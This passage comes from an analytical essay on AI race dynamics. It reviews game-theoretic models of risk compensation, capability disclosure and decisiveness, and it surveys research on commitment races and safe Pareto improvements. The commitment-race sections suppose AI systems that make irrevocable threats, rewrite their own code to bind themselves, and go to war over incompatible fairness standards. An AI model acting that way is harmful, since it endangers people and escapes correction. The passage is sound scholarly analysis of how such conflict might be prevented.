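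Greater enmity never makes the race safer in this model, but it makes safety improvements more likely to help, since hostile states take the largest risks anyway. Stafford and colleagues obtained similar results when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, when no level of knowledge was perfectly safe, and when more than two states competed. The sudden jumps at 17% and 20% occur partly because there are only a few versions to choose from, while real developers can usually adjust in smaller steps.

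The draft also examines which laggards cut corners. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, so it waits. A state that is level with its rival can compete using a version it understands. A laggard is dangerous when it dreads losing and its inferior technology might just work. It cuts corners, and the leader may do the same to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that situation, the laggard catching up reduces the danger, but with less enmity or a less capable laggard, catching up increases it.

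The recipient's position in the race therefore matters to the laboratory. Even a partial control method could make the gamble worthwhile for a hostile competitor that was behind and had been holding back.

A developer with no rivals can respond in much the same way. Suppose it refuses to deploy any system with more than a 10% risk of disaster, and its newest system carries a 15% risk. If a new method cuts this to 8%, the developer deploys the system, and everybody else faces an 8% risk instead of none. The developer's threshold is probably too high for the public, because the developer would bear only a small part of the loss. If dangerous behaviour appears only in more powerful systems, a method that works well on today's systems might also give developers false confidence in the next generation. People who raise these worries may still want safety research to continue. One reason to continue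 is that a research programme is easier to close than to start.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how far two firms will develop a technology before they stop. Both earn more as they develop it, but each advance could cause a disaster that ends the profits of both. When the firms can see each other's decisions, they continue roughly as long as the percentage gain in profit from further development exceeds the hazard, the rate at which they risk disaster.

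Their rule implies that safety improvements can prolong the race. Suppose, for illustration, that each further year of development raises profits by 10%, while the yearly hazard starts at zero and climbs by 2 percentage points a year. The firms stop after five years, having run a total risk of about 22%. If a safety method halves the climb, they stop after ten years, with a total risk of about 39%. With the same method, the total risk would be only about 16% if further development stopped being profitable after six years. Here too, the outcome depends on how long the firms can keep profiting from further development.

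### How much of the gain survives

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of the effect in a simulated race between three AI laboratories. Each laboratory uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 5% for safety research. They take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of a catastrophe during that time is 75%.

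If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories didn't change their behaviour, the risk would fall to 63%. In the simulation, they respond by putting 61% of their computing power into capability research, so the risk falls only to 66%. For larger gains in productivity, too, their response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk, so most of the benefit remains.

These figures describe a scenario, since Gan took the 75% from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed many of the other inputs. Gan also fixed the share of computing power that goes to safety, so the laboratories cannot respond to a better method by reducing that share. But the simulation shows that risk compensation can be substantial but incomplete.

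More spending on safety has a similar effect. When Gan raised every laboratory's safety share in the model from 5% to 25%, the laboratories raced harder, but the risk still fell from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common speed limit, the risk fell to 4%. Gan applied this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

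A regulator can decide whether better safety research produces lower risk or faster progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) discusses a proposal to cap the existential risk each company may create per month, for example at 1%, with outside assessors judging the risk. Under such a cap, a company with a better control method can use the added safety to go faster, but it can't exceed the regulator's limit. If the regulator fixes the development dates instead, the same method lowers the risk.

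*Cooperating against Catastrophe* offers a more hopeful result. In its model, firms face no risk as long as their systems stay below a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. Reducing the danger of going above the threshold encourages racing, but making the threshold rise faster encourages restraint because firms can earn more while staying below it.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they develop at full speed, and the threshold rises at half that speed. Both firms do better by keeping pace with the threshold than by racing if the yearly hazard from racing is above 10% × (1 − 0.5) = 5%. If the threshold rises at four-fifths of full speed, the hazard only has to be above 2%. Even then, the firms may race if each expects the other to. A method that reliably controls the next generation of systems would raise the threshold, while an emergency switch that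 sometimes stops a runaway system would only make crossing the threshold less dangerous.

### Drivers, hockey players and an AI game

Most of the evidence about how people respond to safety measures comes from other activities. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) summarises several older studies. In 1975, Peltzman reported that people drove more aggressively after seat-belt laws, which offset part of the protection. In 2004, Hagel and Meeuwisse linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. Wilde made a stronger claim in his 1982 theory of risk homeostasis, proposing that populations maintain a target level of risk. If that were generally true, people would use up every safety improvement, but the offset Peltzman reported was partial.

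Modeling Cooperation thinks that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of measures such as seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it. Competition could lead AI developers to respond to added safety by increasing their risk-taking more than motorists do, because most motorists gain little by arriving first. Hockey players may be a closer comparison because they also compete.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played an artificial race in pairs. In each round, a safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move paid more and took the player forward one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five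 rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

With the same choices, a player whose maximum risk is 60% faces a third less risk than one whose maximum is 90%. If players compensated for this, the 60% group should have made more unsafe moves. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference, and so no clear sign that players offset the reduction. Unsafe moves appeared to be more common in the 10% group, but from the second round onwards that difference was not statistically significant either.

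Players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. They also seemed more willing to take risks when they were behind, although the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers had planned neither analysis in advance. Both patterns fit the idea that competition drives risk-taking, and they also suggest that a control method may do little harm if rivals see each other behaving cautiously. But in this game a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both competitors. Companies may also weigh risks differently from volunteers.

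### When only careful developers adopt a safeguard

In the original puzzle, every company receives the new method. According to a 2026 argument, technical safety research could raise the chance of catastrophe because only some companies would use its results. This argument's premises are that developers with more capable AI improve it faster, that careful developers progress more slowly than reckless ones, that reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that, without strong regulation, careful developers will adopt more of the safeguards researchers recommend.

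Each new safeguard would slow down careful developers and let reckless ones pull ahead. Investors would back the leaders, whose AI systems would also help them build better ones. The most dangerous combination would be strong safety research with weak regulation.

A hypothetical example shows how competition could use up the added safety. A careful and a reckless laboratory each have a 50% chance of building the first superhuman system. The careful one would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the reckless one 30%, so the overall risk is 17.5%. A new safeguard cuts the careful laboratory's risk to 2% but slows it down, so its chance of being first drops to 30%. The overall risk rises to 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 30% = 21.6%. Because most of the risk comes from the reckless laboratory, even a drop in the careful laboratory's chance of being first from 50% to 44% would cancel the benefit.

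The first premise is plausible if AI systems do much of the research on their successors, but it leaves out copying, which helps laggards keep up. The second is perhaps the weakest, as the argument's own defence concedes. The defence also concedes that the leading laboratories had similar capabilities in 2026 despite their different attitudes to safety.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) call the extra cost of making a system safe the "safety tax". Whether safety slows a developer down depends on this tax, which can be small or even negative. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast but unsafe, so its maker has to provide both safety and performance. A careful developer would lose little by adopting a safeguard that customers wanted anyway.

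The third premise is reasonable as long as reckless developers reject the safeguards. But if these developers adopt the safeguards, they may benefit more than anyone, because they are the most likely to be at the performance limit already. This makes the fourth premise crucial. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats developers as willing to give up some usefulness for safety, which suggests that even a rushed developer might adopt a safeguard that reduces usefulness only slightly. It also warns that the loss of usefulness may not be the main obstacle to a safety measure, since politics matters too.

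The argument is strongest for safeguards such as long tests before release, which take time and give the developer little in return. But reckless developers need the laboratory's forty-page method as much as careful ones do, so publishing it is unlikely to put careful developers at a disadvantage.

Giving the method only to the more careful developers would not reliably make the race safer. Jensen and colleagues modelled a similar choice, subsidising one competitor's computing power. This usually made a disaster less likely if the competitor was much more concerned about safety than its rivals, but often made one more likely if it was only somewhat more concerned. A laboratory that favoured a slightly more responsible rival could therefore do harm, even if it had judged that rival's character correctly.

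Regulation could make reckless developers adopt safeguards too, but it has to cover the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety standards can backfire if they apply only to the specialist. Appropriate standards for both companies commit each to a level of safety, which makes the product safer and better-performing than it would be without regulation. Gan's simulation suggests that, in a race between developers, safety requirements would achieve far more if combined with a limit on speed.

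## Whether knowing where rivals stand makes a race more dangerous

The laboratory could reveal less about its progress to rivals by omitting the tests on its largest unreleased system from its paper. Whether it should depends on how rivals behave once they know who is ahead. They might give up if they learn they are far behind, or drop their precautions to win if they learn they are almost level.

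In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams run the least risk when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In a later model that adds luck, teams are usually safer knowing their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

### How skimping on safety wins the race

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' systems do no harm.

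The size of μ determines how much capability matters. A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 10, that seldom makes up for a lack of capability. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can give up slightly more than half its precautions and beat a team that has the highest capability and keeps all its precautions.

On the enmity scale, a team gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it gradually, as each cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others.

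### What the teams know

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level, *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by *d* × *es*/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by *d*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*).

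In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state of ignorance, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Developers who can compare their systems with their rivals' on public tests now know more about where they stand.

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, strong teams choose more safety, since they will probably win anyway. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety of *x* ÷ (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. The race is dangerous when every team happens to be weak, because even the winner has then taken few precautions.

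If everybody knows everybody's capability, the result depends on the leader's margin over the team in second place. Call this margin Δ (delta), and suppose the leader chooses a safety of *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore attacks if

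*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking this attack, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a margin of 0.5 allows complete safety, while a margin of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2. If the two teams are tied, the leader takes no precautions.

The overall risk of disaster is the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. In the formulas below, *k* stands for 1 + *e*(*n* − 1).

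| What teams know | Risk when μ is small | Risk when μ is large |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(*en*), if μ < *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*k*), if μ < *k* | *k*^*n* ÷ ((*n* + 1)μ^*n*) |
| Everybody's capability | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if μ < *e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)^(*n* + 1) ÷ (*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*) |

### Two races worked through

Take two teams with an enmity of 1, and let μ be 2. If they know nothing, each chooses a safety of 2 ÷ (1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk.

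If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. The more capable team wins. The larger of two random capabilities averages two-thirds of μ, which is 4/3 here, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the average risk is 1/3.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its margin, up to a maximum of 1. The margin averages 2/3, but counting every margin above 1 as 1 lowers average safety to 7/12, so the risk of disaster is 5/12. In this race, each addition to the teams' knowledge makes a disaster more likely.

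If enmity and μ both fall to 0.5, teams that know nothing choose a safety of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 2) = 1/2, which gives a risk of 1/2. With private knowledge, safety is capability divided by 1.5. The winner's capability averages 1/3, so its safety averages 2/9 and the risk is 7/9. With public knowledge, safety is twice the margin. The margin averages 1/6, so safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. Ignorance is still safest, but public knowledge is now safer than private knowledge.

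Lower enmity causes this reversal. A team that is behind and doesn't much mind losing won't try to close a modest lead, so a leader that can see its lead can be careful without much risk of being overtaken. When capabilities are private, the leader can't tell that it is ahead, and slowing down to be safer might let a less careful team win.

The same formulas show what happens with more teams or a larger μ:

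| Teams | Enmity | μ | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

When μ is large, public knowledge is much more dangerous than private knowledge. A public race is risky whenever the second team happens to be close to the leader, which is fairly common, while a private race is risky only if every team is weak, which is rare and becomes rarer as more teams join. So going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5% in the private case but more than doubles it in the public one.

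When μ is 2, adding three teams does more harm than revealing every team's capabilities. A laboratory deciding what to publish should therefore probably worry more about how many competitors its method would bring into the race than about whether its test results show that it is ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share what they know about their capabilities when enmity and μ are both low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They also warned that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement might depend on.

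### When luck can beat a lead

In that model, a team with the slightest advantage is certain to win. This explains why a close race is so dangerous: a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, argued that real research involves more luck than this. They modelled two states that compete to build a powerful military technology, and used a logistic contest function to set each state's chance of winning. If a state's performance (capability minus safety) exceeds its rival's by *L*, its chance of winning is

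1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*mL*)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the winner is random. For a state with a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is 62% when *m* is 5 and 88% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, even the smallest lead becomes decisive, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. (Roussel and colleagues use the same kind of function in their model of a pause, with a measure of technological uncertainty that is the inverse of decisiveness.)

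Two states that know they are exactly level show what luck changes. If one of them lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises at a rate of *m*/4, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. The cost is the extra risk of disaster, which it bears only if it wins, or half the time. Setting *es* × *m*/4 equal to 1/2 gives

*s* = 2/(*em*), up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.9, evenly matched rivals are completely safe when *m* is below about 2.2. Their risk rises to 56% when *m* is 5 and to 78% when it is 10. In the model without luck, their risk would be 100%.

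Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that greater decisiveness increases the risk when states know no one's capability or only their own, except where the risk is zero. When capabilities are public knowledge, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one that is almost pure chance. In their simulations, the risk rises sharply with decisiveness (*m*), then falls slightly once *m* passes about 20.

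They also prove that states with no knowledge of capabilities are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. Whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge depends on *m*. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, private knowledge is riskier up to an *m* of about 6, and public knowledge is riskier above that.

Luck reduces the risk more slowly when knowledge is private than when it is public. With public knowledge, most of the danger comes from near equals, who gain the most from a small improvement in performance. Luck makes that improvement less valuable, so they quickly become more careful. With private knowledge, the danger comes mainly from weak states that gamble because they don't know where they stand. Luck gives them less reason to gamble, but it also gives them a better chance of winning, which offsets part of the reduction in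 risk.

Even in a highly decisive race, the difference in risk between public and private knowledge can be small. For the same enmity and μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which assume luck plays no part, give a risk of about 49% in both cases.

Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are still searching among many ideas for one that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer extra effort would bring a state to a weapon. By 1942 the estimates were much more certain, and extra effort was more likely to lead to progress.

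They advise making capabilities public early in a technology's development and keeping them private in the final stage. The laboratory's rivals have nearly finished their systems, so its race is probably in the final stage. If the rivals are close behind, the laboratory should leave the tests on its largest system out of the paper. If they are far behind, revealing the gap could persuade them not to gamble.

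In an online summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, which the model without luck would not predict. Uncertainty about how to make progress could explain this, as could worries about reputation or regulation, or low enmity between the laboratories.

### Missiles and satellites

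Emery-Xu and colleagues also looked for these patterns in past races. In the late 1950s the United States Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet production. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had learnt that it was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly revealed how few missiles it had.

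This example is weaker than it looks, because ignorance may have started the rush but can't explain why it continued. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned it was ahead.

The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 fits the theory better, because news that a rival was slightly ahead made the Americans hurry. Each country knew the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans had underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch, he made the delayed American project urgent. An American test failed in December, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958.

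Secrecy can prevent such a reaction. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret during the 1970s and 1980s, and its rivals did not start their own programmes in response, apparently because they didn't know how far behind they were.

These examples show how fast states worked, but not how much risk they took. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose them to illustrate a model they had already built, so the examples are a weak test of it.

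A more direct test would show some competitors their rivals' progress and hide it from others. In the AI game run by Fernández Domingos and Han, groups differed instead in how much risk they faced. The results do support the models' assumption that the competitive situation matters more than character. Players' general attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their unsafe moves once the researchers accounted for players' positions and earlier events in the game.

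### When the loser can cause the disaster

The loser of a race might still cause an accident while testing its system, so Emery-Xu and colleagues considered a version of their model in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. If the winner has a safety of 0.9 and the loser 0.4, overall safety is 0.9 when only the winner counts and 0.65 when both count equally.

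In this version, each state also has more reason to neglect precautions, because overall safety depends partly on its rival and it gets less of the benefit of its own efforts. Countries are similarly tempted to leave cutting carbon emissions to others. Suppose the states know nothing about capabilities, have an enmity of 1 and would choose a safety of 0.8 if only the winner's safety counted. If both states' safety counted equally, each would choose 0.4.

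Weak states may become more careful, since their precautions now matter even if they lose. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the temptation to neglect safety is stronger, so the overall risk rises. Once enmity falls somewhat below 1, weak states take enough extra care that moderately capable states, which are more likely to win, become the most dangerous. The online summary therefore recommends paying more attention to highly capable competitors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. This gives others a reason to help the laboratory, but it is a weaker reason for the laboratory to give its method to rivals that are far behind.

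A state also becomes less careful if its rival doesn't much mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to mind disasters more than autocracies do, because democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Making careless governments more afraid of an accident could therefore make their rivals more careful too.

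### What a published method would change

Both models cover what happens when teams learn how capable they and their rivals are, but not what happens when teams learn how to solve a problem. Each model holds fixed the number of competitors, the cost of safety and the decisiveness of the race, all of which a published control method could change. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that their model leaves out the choice of whether to enter a race, which is the choice that matters most for rivals that are holding back.

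The models can still give a rough idea of what happens if publication helps a laggard catch up. Suppose luck plays no part, and the leader and the laggard know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 1. The leader's safety then equals its margin, so if publication narrows the margin from 0.6 to 0.2, the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk would rise from 0% to 60%, and with an enmity of 0.2 it would stay at 0%.

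Luck makes the change smaller. Emery-Xu and colleagues did not calculate this case, but for an enmity of 1 their equations give:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Risk with a margin of 0.6 | Risk with a margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 51% | 76% |
| No luck | 40% | 80% |

At a margin of 0.6, the risk is higher when *m* is 10 than when there is no luck, because the laggard takes fewer precautions than the leader and now sometimes wins.

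A control method might also reduce how much performance teams give up for safety. In the original model, a team gives up 1 unit of performance for each unit of safety. If every team gives up *t* units instead, the same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety of Δ/(*te*). With an enmity of 1 and a margin of 0.2, reducing *t* from 1 to 1/3 would return the risk to 40%, and reducing it to 1/5 would remove the risk. In this model, a method that becomes available to everyone makes the race safer only if it reduces *t* by a larger proportion than it reduces the leader's margin. This assumes no risk compensation, in which teams would use the performance they save to build more powerful systems.

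That calculation compares a world without the method to one in which everybody has it. But the laboratory can already use its method in secret, so publishing would not make its own precautions easier, and could narrow its lead. The main benefit would be to make the laggard safer. In the model without luck, this has no value because the laggard never wins. It matters more if the laggard could win by chance or cause a disaster while losing.

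Publication could also make the race more decisive. Competitors who had been unsure whether anyone could control a superhuman system would learn that a solution exists and how to reach it, so further effort would be more likely to bring victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues didn't model this, but their results suggest it would increase the risk.

Catching up does not always increase the danger, though. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile laggard may gamble while it is behind and stop once it catches up.

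Knowing each other's positions can also help rivals keep an agreement. In the models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each team decides once and can't react to what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time. A leader can advance a certain distance beyond what safety research supports, then pause until either that research or its rival catches up. Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain. A laboratory that hopes for an agreement to slow down therefore has a reason to reveal its position, even though this might make a single all-out race more dangerous.

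### News that breaks a fragile peace

Knowledge could also end an agreement. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) is about situations where people cooperate until they become too pessimistic, and a single breakdown ends cooperation for good. Kirk has in mind bankruptcies, sovereign defaults and revolts, not AI.

Suppose two firms will keep a pact as long as they think it has at least a 50% chance of being sound, and they currently put that chance at 60%. An accurate report is equally likely to raise their estimate to 90% or lower it to 30%. The pact survives without the report but has a 50% chance of collapsing with it. The report is unbiased, since the two possible estimates average 60%. It does harm because the firms would keep the pact at 60% anyway, so raising their estimate changes nothing, while lowering it to 30% makes them abandon the pact.

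Kirk argues that more precise information generally lowers the chance of survival near such a threshold. In some situations, cooperation could not survive full transparency but could survive if everyone's information were vague enough. People who could decide in advance how much everyone learns would then choose some vagueness.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Collapse must be permanent and leave everyone with nothing. The players must interpret evidence correctly, share the same beliefs and change their behaviour abruptly at the threshold. They must also choose together how precise their information will be, and none may secretly learn more. AI companies and governments that spy on one another would violate that last assumption.

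The effect of a report also depends on the firms' initial estimate. If the two firms began with an estimate of 40%, the pact would collapse without a report. A report that was equally likely to move the estimate to 70% or 10% would save the pact half the time.

Kirk's paper is also a single-author preprint, and parts of the mathematics appear to be wrong. In its main example, players receive noisy signals about whether to continue. The calculation has false alarms becoming certain as the signals approach perfect precision, when they should disappear. An inequality in the proof of the general result also seems to be reversed. The two-firm example shows that the mechanism is possible, but Kirk's broader claims need a corrected proof.

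A control method could still be news of this kind for governments that hold back because they believe nobody can control a superhuman system. It would also give those governments the means to use such a system, an effect that Kirk's model leaves out.

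## Why solutions to coordination problems can also start contests

A coordination scheme is an arrangement that lets rivals act together when each has reason not to. Unlike a control method, which anyone who learns it can use alone and in secret, a coordination scheme works only if the other rivals know about it. If the laboratory's researchers found a way for rival states to bind themselves to a pause in AI development, they would have to tell those states about it.

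The researchers could still choose when to tell states about a solution. Suppose they can build an AI system that will follow a published policy whatever happens, and a test that lets outsiders confirm this. Two states could use these to promise each other a pause that both could rely on. But either state could also use them to make a threat it could not withdraw, or to lock in a demand for most of the gains from advanced AI. This danger differs from Bostrom's commitment hazard, in which information weakens commitments, because here commitments become easy to make and impossible to undo.

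A scheme of this kind can start a contest over who commits first, and another over who runs it.

### Committing before thinking

In the game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, if the other driver sees it happen. The same logic applies when two parties, A and B, divide something worth 10. Each can stay flexible or make a demand for 8 that it can never lower. The figures in the table are invented, and A's payoff is listed first.

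| | B stays flexible | B locks in a demand for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A locks in a demand for 8** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that two parties who cannot make binding commitments eventually compromise and take 5 each. Then somebody shows them how to make such commitments. If A commits to demanding 8 and B finds out in time, B can only choose between 2 and nothing, so A gets 8. Each party now wants to commit first.

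But news takes time to arrive, so each party may have to choose before it can see what the other has done. If *p* is the chance that the other party will lock in, locking in is worth 8(1 − *p*) and staying flexible is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Locking in is better whenever *p* is below 0.6. Two parties who both reason this way will each lock in 60% of the time. They will collide 36% of the time, and each can expect only 3.2, compared with 5 before they learnt that commitment was possible.

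*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for AI systems that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such a system would threaten anyone it expected to give in, and would give in to any threat it believed. Among people, concern for reputation usually discourages giving in, since a child who hands over lunch money to a bully can expect the bully to come back. But reputation may not be enough when the stakes are very high or the parties will never meet again.

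The parties would do better as a group if they all learnt more before committing themselves, but each gains by committing before the others do. A party is effectively first if the others learn of its commitment while they are still free to respond to it, even if it didn't commit earliest in time. A party may therefore avoid thinking about its rivals until it has made its own commitment, and that commitment may be foolish.

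Even commitments to fairness can lead to conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish bullies, but with different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two systems meet many years later, they go to war.

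The standards can differ when, for example, A and B are dividing 10 units of computing power and B has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 6⅔ and B 3⅓, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If A will fight for its 6⅔ and B for its 5, their demands total 11⅔ units, so they can't both be met.

Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. One objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He replied that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, but an AI system might do it by changing its code. Other systems could also find its threats easier to believe, and some systems might be hard to retaliate against. Another objection is that power matters more than bargaining skill, because nobody will give up more to avoid a threat than they would lose if it were carried out. That suggests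 commitment races matter most between rivals of similar strength, which a published control method might create.

### Refusing, looking away and leaving room to change

A party could make greedy demands unprofitable by sometimes refusing them. Suppose it thinks 5 out of 10 is fair and a rival demands 6. If it accepts with a probability just below five-sixths, the rival can expect slightly less than 5 and would do better to ask for 5. This should deter a rival that knows about the policy and has not yet committed itself. It works less well when the parties disagree about what is fair. In the computing example, B would accept A's demand for 6⅔ just under 75% of the time. At least a quarter of their negotiations would fail even though both thought they were being reasonable, but that is much better than certain war.

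A party could also refuse to learn its rivals' commitments, so that these could not influence it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on this idea. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" and made the weaker claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. A simpler problem is that two parties who both refuse to look can still lock in incompatible demands.

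Making commitments conditional might not make them safer, according to an April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. For instance, a party could demand 60% of a prize unless it found that its rival had already made an incompatible demand. Rivals who know that the party will back down can exploit it by demanding more, so the party may decide to keep its commitment unconditional.

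Another proposal would impose a waiting period on everyone. No commitment would bind until the period ended, and each party would then confirm or withdraw its commitment based on what the others had done. This would create new races, according to the proposal itself. Every party would also have to accept the same procedure, and somebody would have to enforce it.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that reconsider a plan when they become aware of a possibility they had never thought of. This could save an agent from a commitment it made too early. But its rivals might struggle to tell a real discovery from an excuse, and would then trust its promises less.

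Conditional commitments can also make cooperation possible. A party might promise to cooperate only if its rival has made the same promise, which removes the fear of being the only one to hold back. The technique that starts a commitment race could therefore also end the race to build AI, if both sides used it to promise cooperation before either used it to make demands.

### Making a failed bargain less destructive

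The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to limit the damage when bargaining fails. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. One historical precedent is single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. AI systems might similarly agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, without having to agree on what a fair division was.

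Another version is a surrogate goal, which gives threateners something harmless to threaten. For example, the designers of a system that protects a power grid could make it treat the display of a certain meaningless number as slightly worse than a blackout. An attacker would then do better to threaten to display the number. If the system gave in no more often than before, the attacker would lose nothing, and a failed negotiation would not cause a blackout.

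*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies agreements to renegotiate. Each party keeps its original demand but adds a clause naming a better outcome to switch to if bargaining fails. If both clauses name the same outcome, the parties switch to it. Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each would choose such an arrangement for itself, and neither would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded.

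In the earlier table, a party that concedes gets 2, so a collision would now give each party 2 instead of 0. If both still locked in 60% of the time, each could expect 3.92 instead of 3.2. But locking in would no longer carry any extra risk. A party that locked in would get 8 instead of 5 against a flexible rival, and would get 2 either way against a committed one. If both parties responded by always locking in, which would be another form of risk compensation, each would get only 2, less than the 3.2 they could expect without the safety net.

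A party could prevent this by joining only if its rival's demands would not rise as a result. That is hard to check because it requires knowing what the rival would have demanded in circumstances that never arose. For example, a rival might demand 60% whether or not the other party joins, but might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other party would refuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled whether a party should object to this.

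The parties might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, or commit early to something that rules out all of them. Surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment, so a party that is late could lose out here too. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines promises that others can verify afterwards. In one version, the parties play a token game and let its result settle the real dispute. They still have to agree on the token game first, which is a smaller coordination problem but may still be hard.

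### The Baruch Plan

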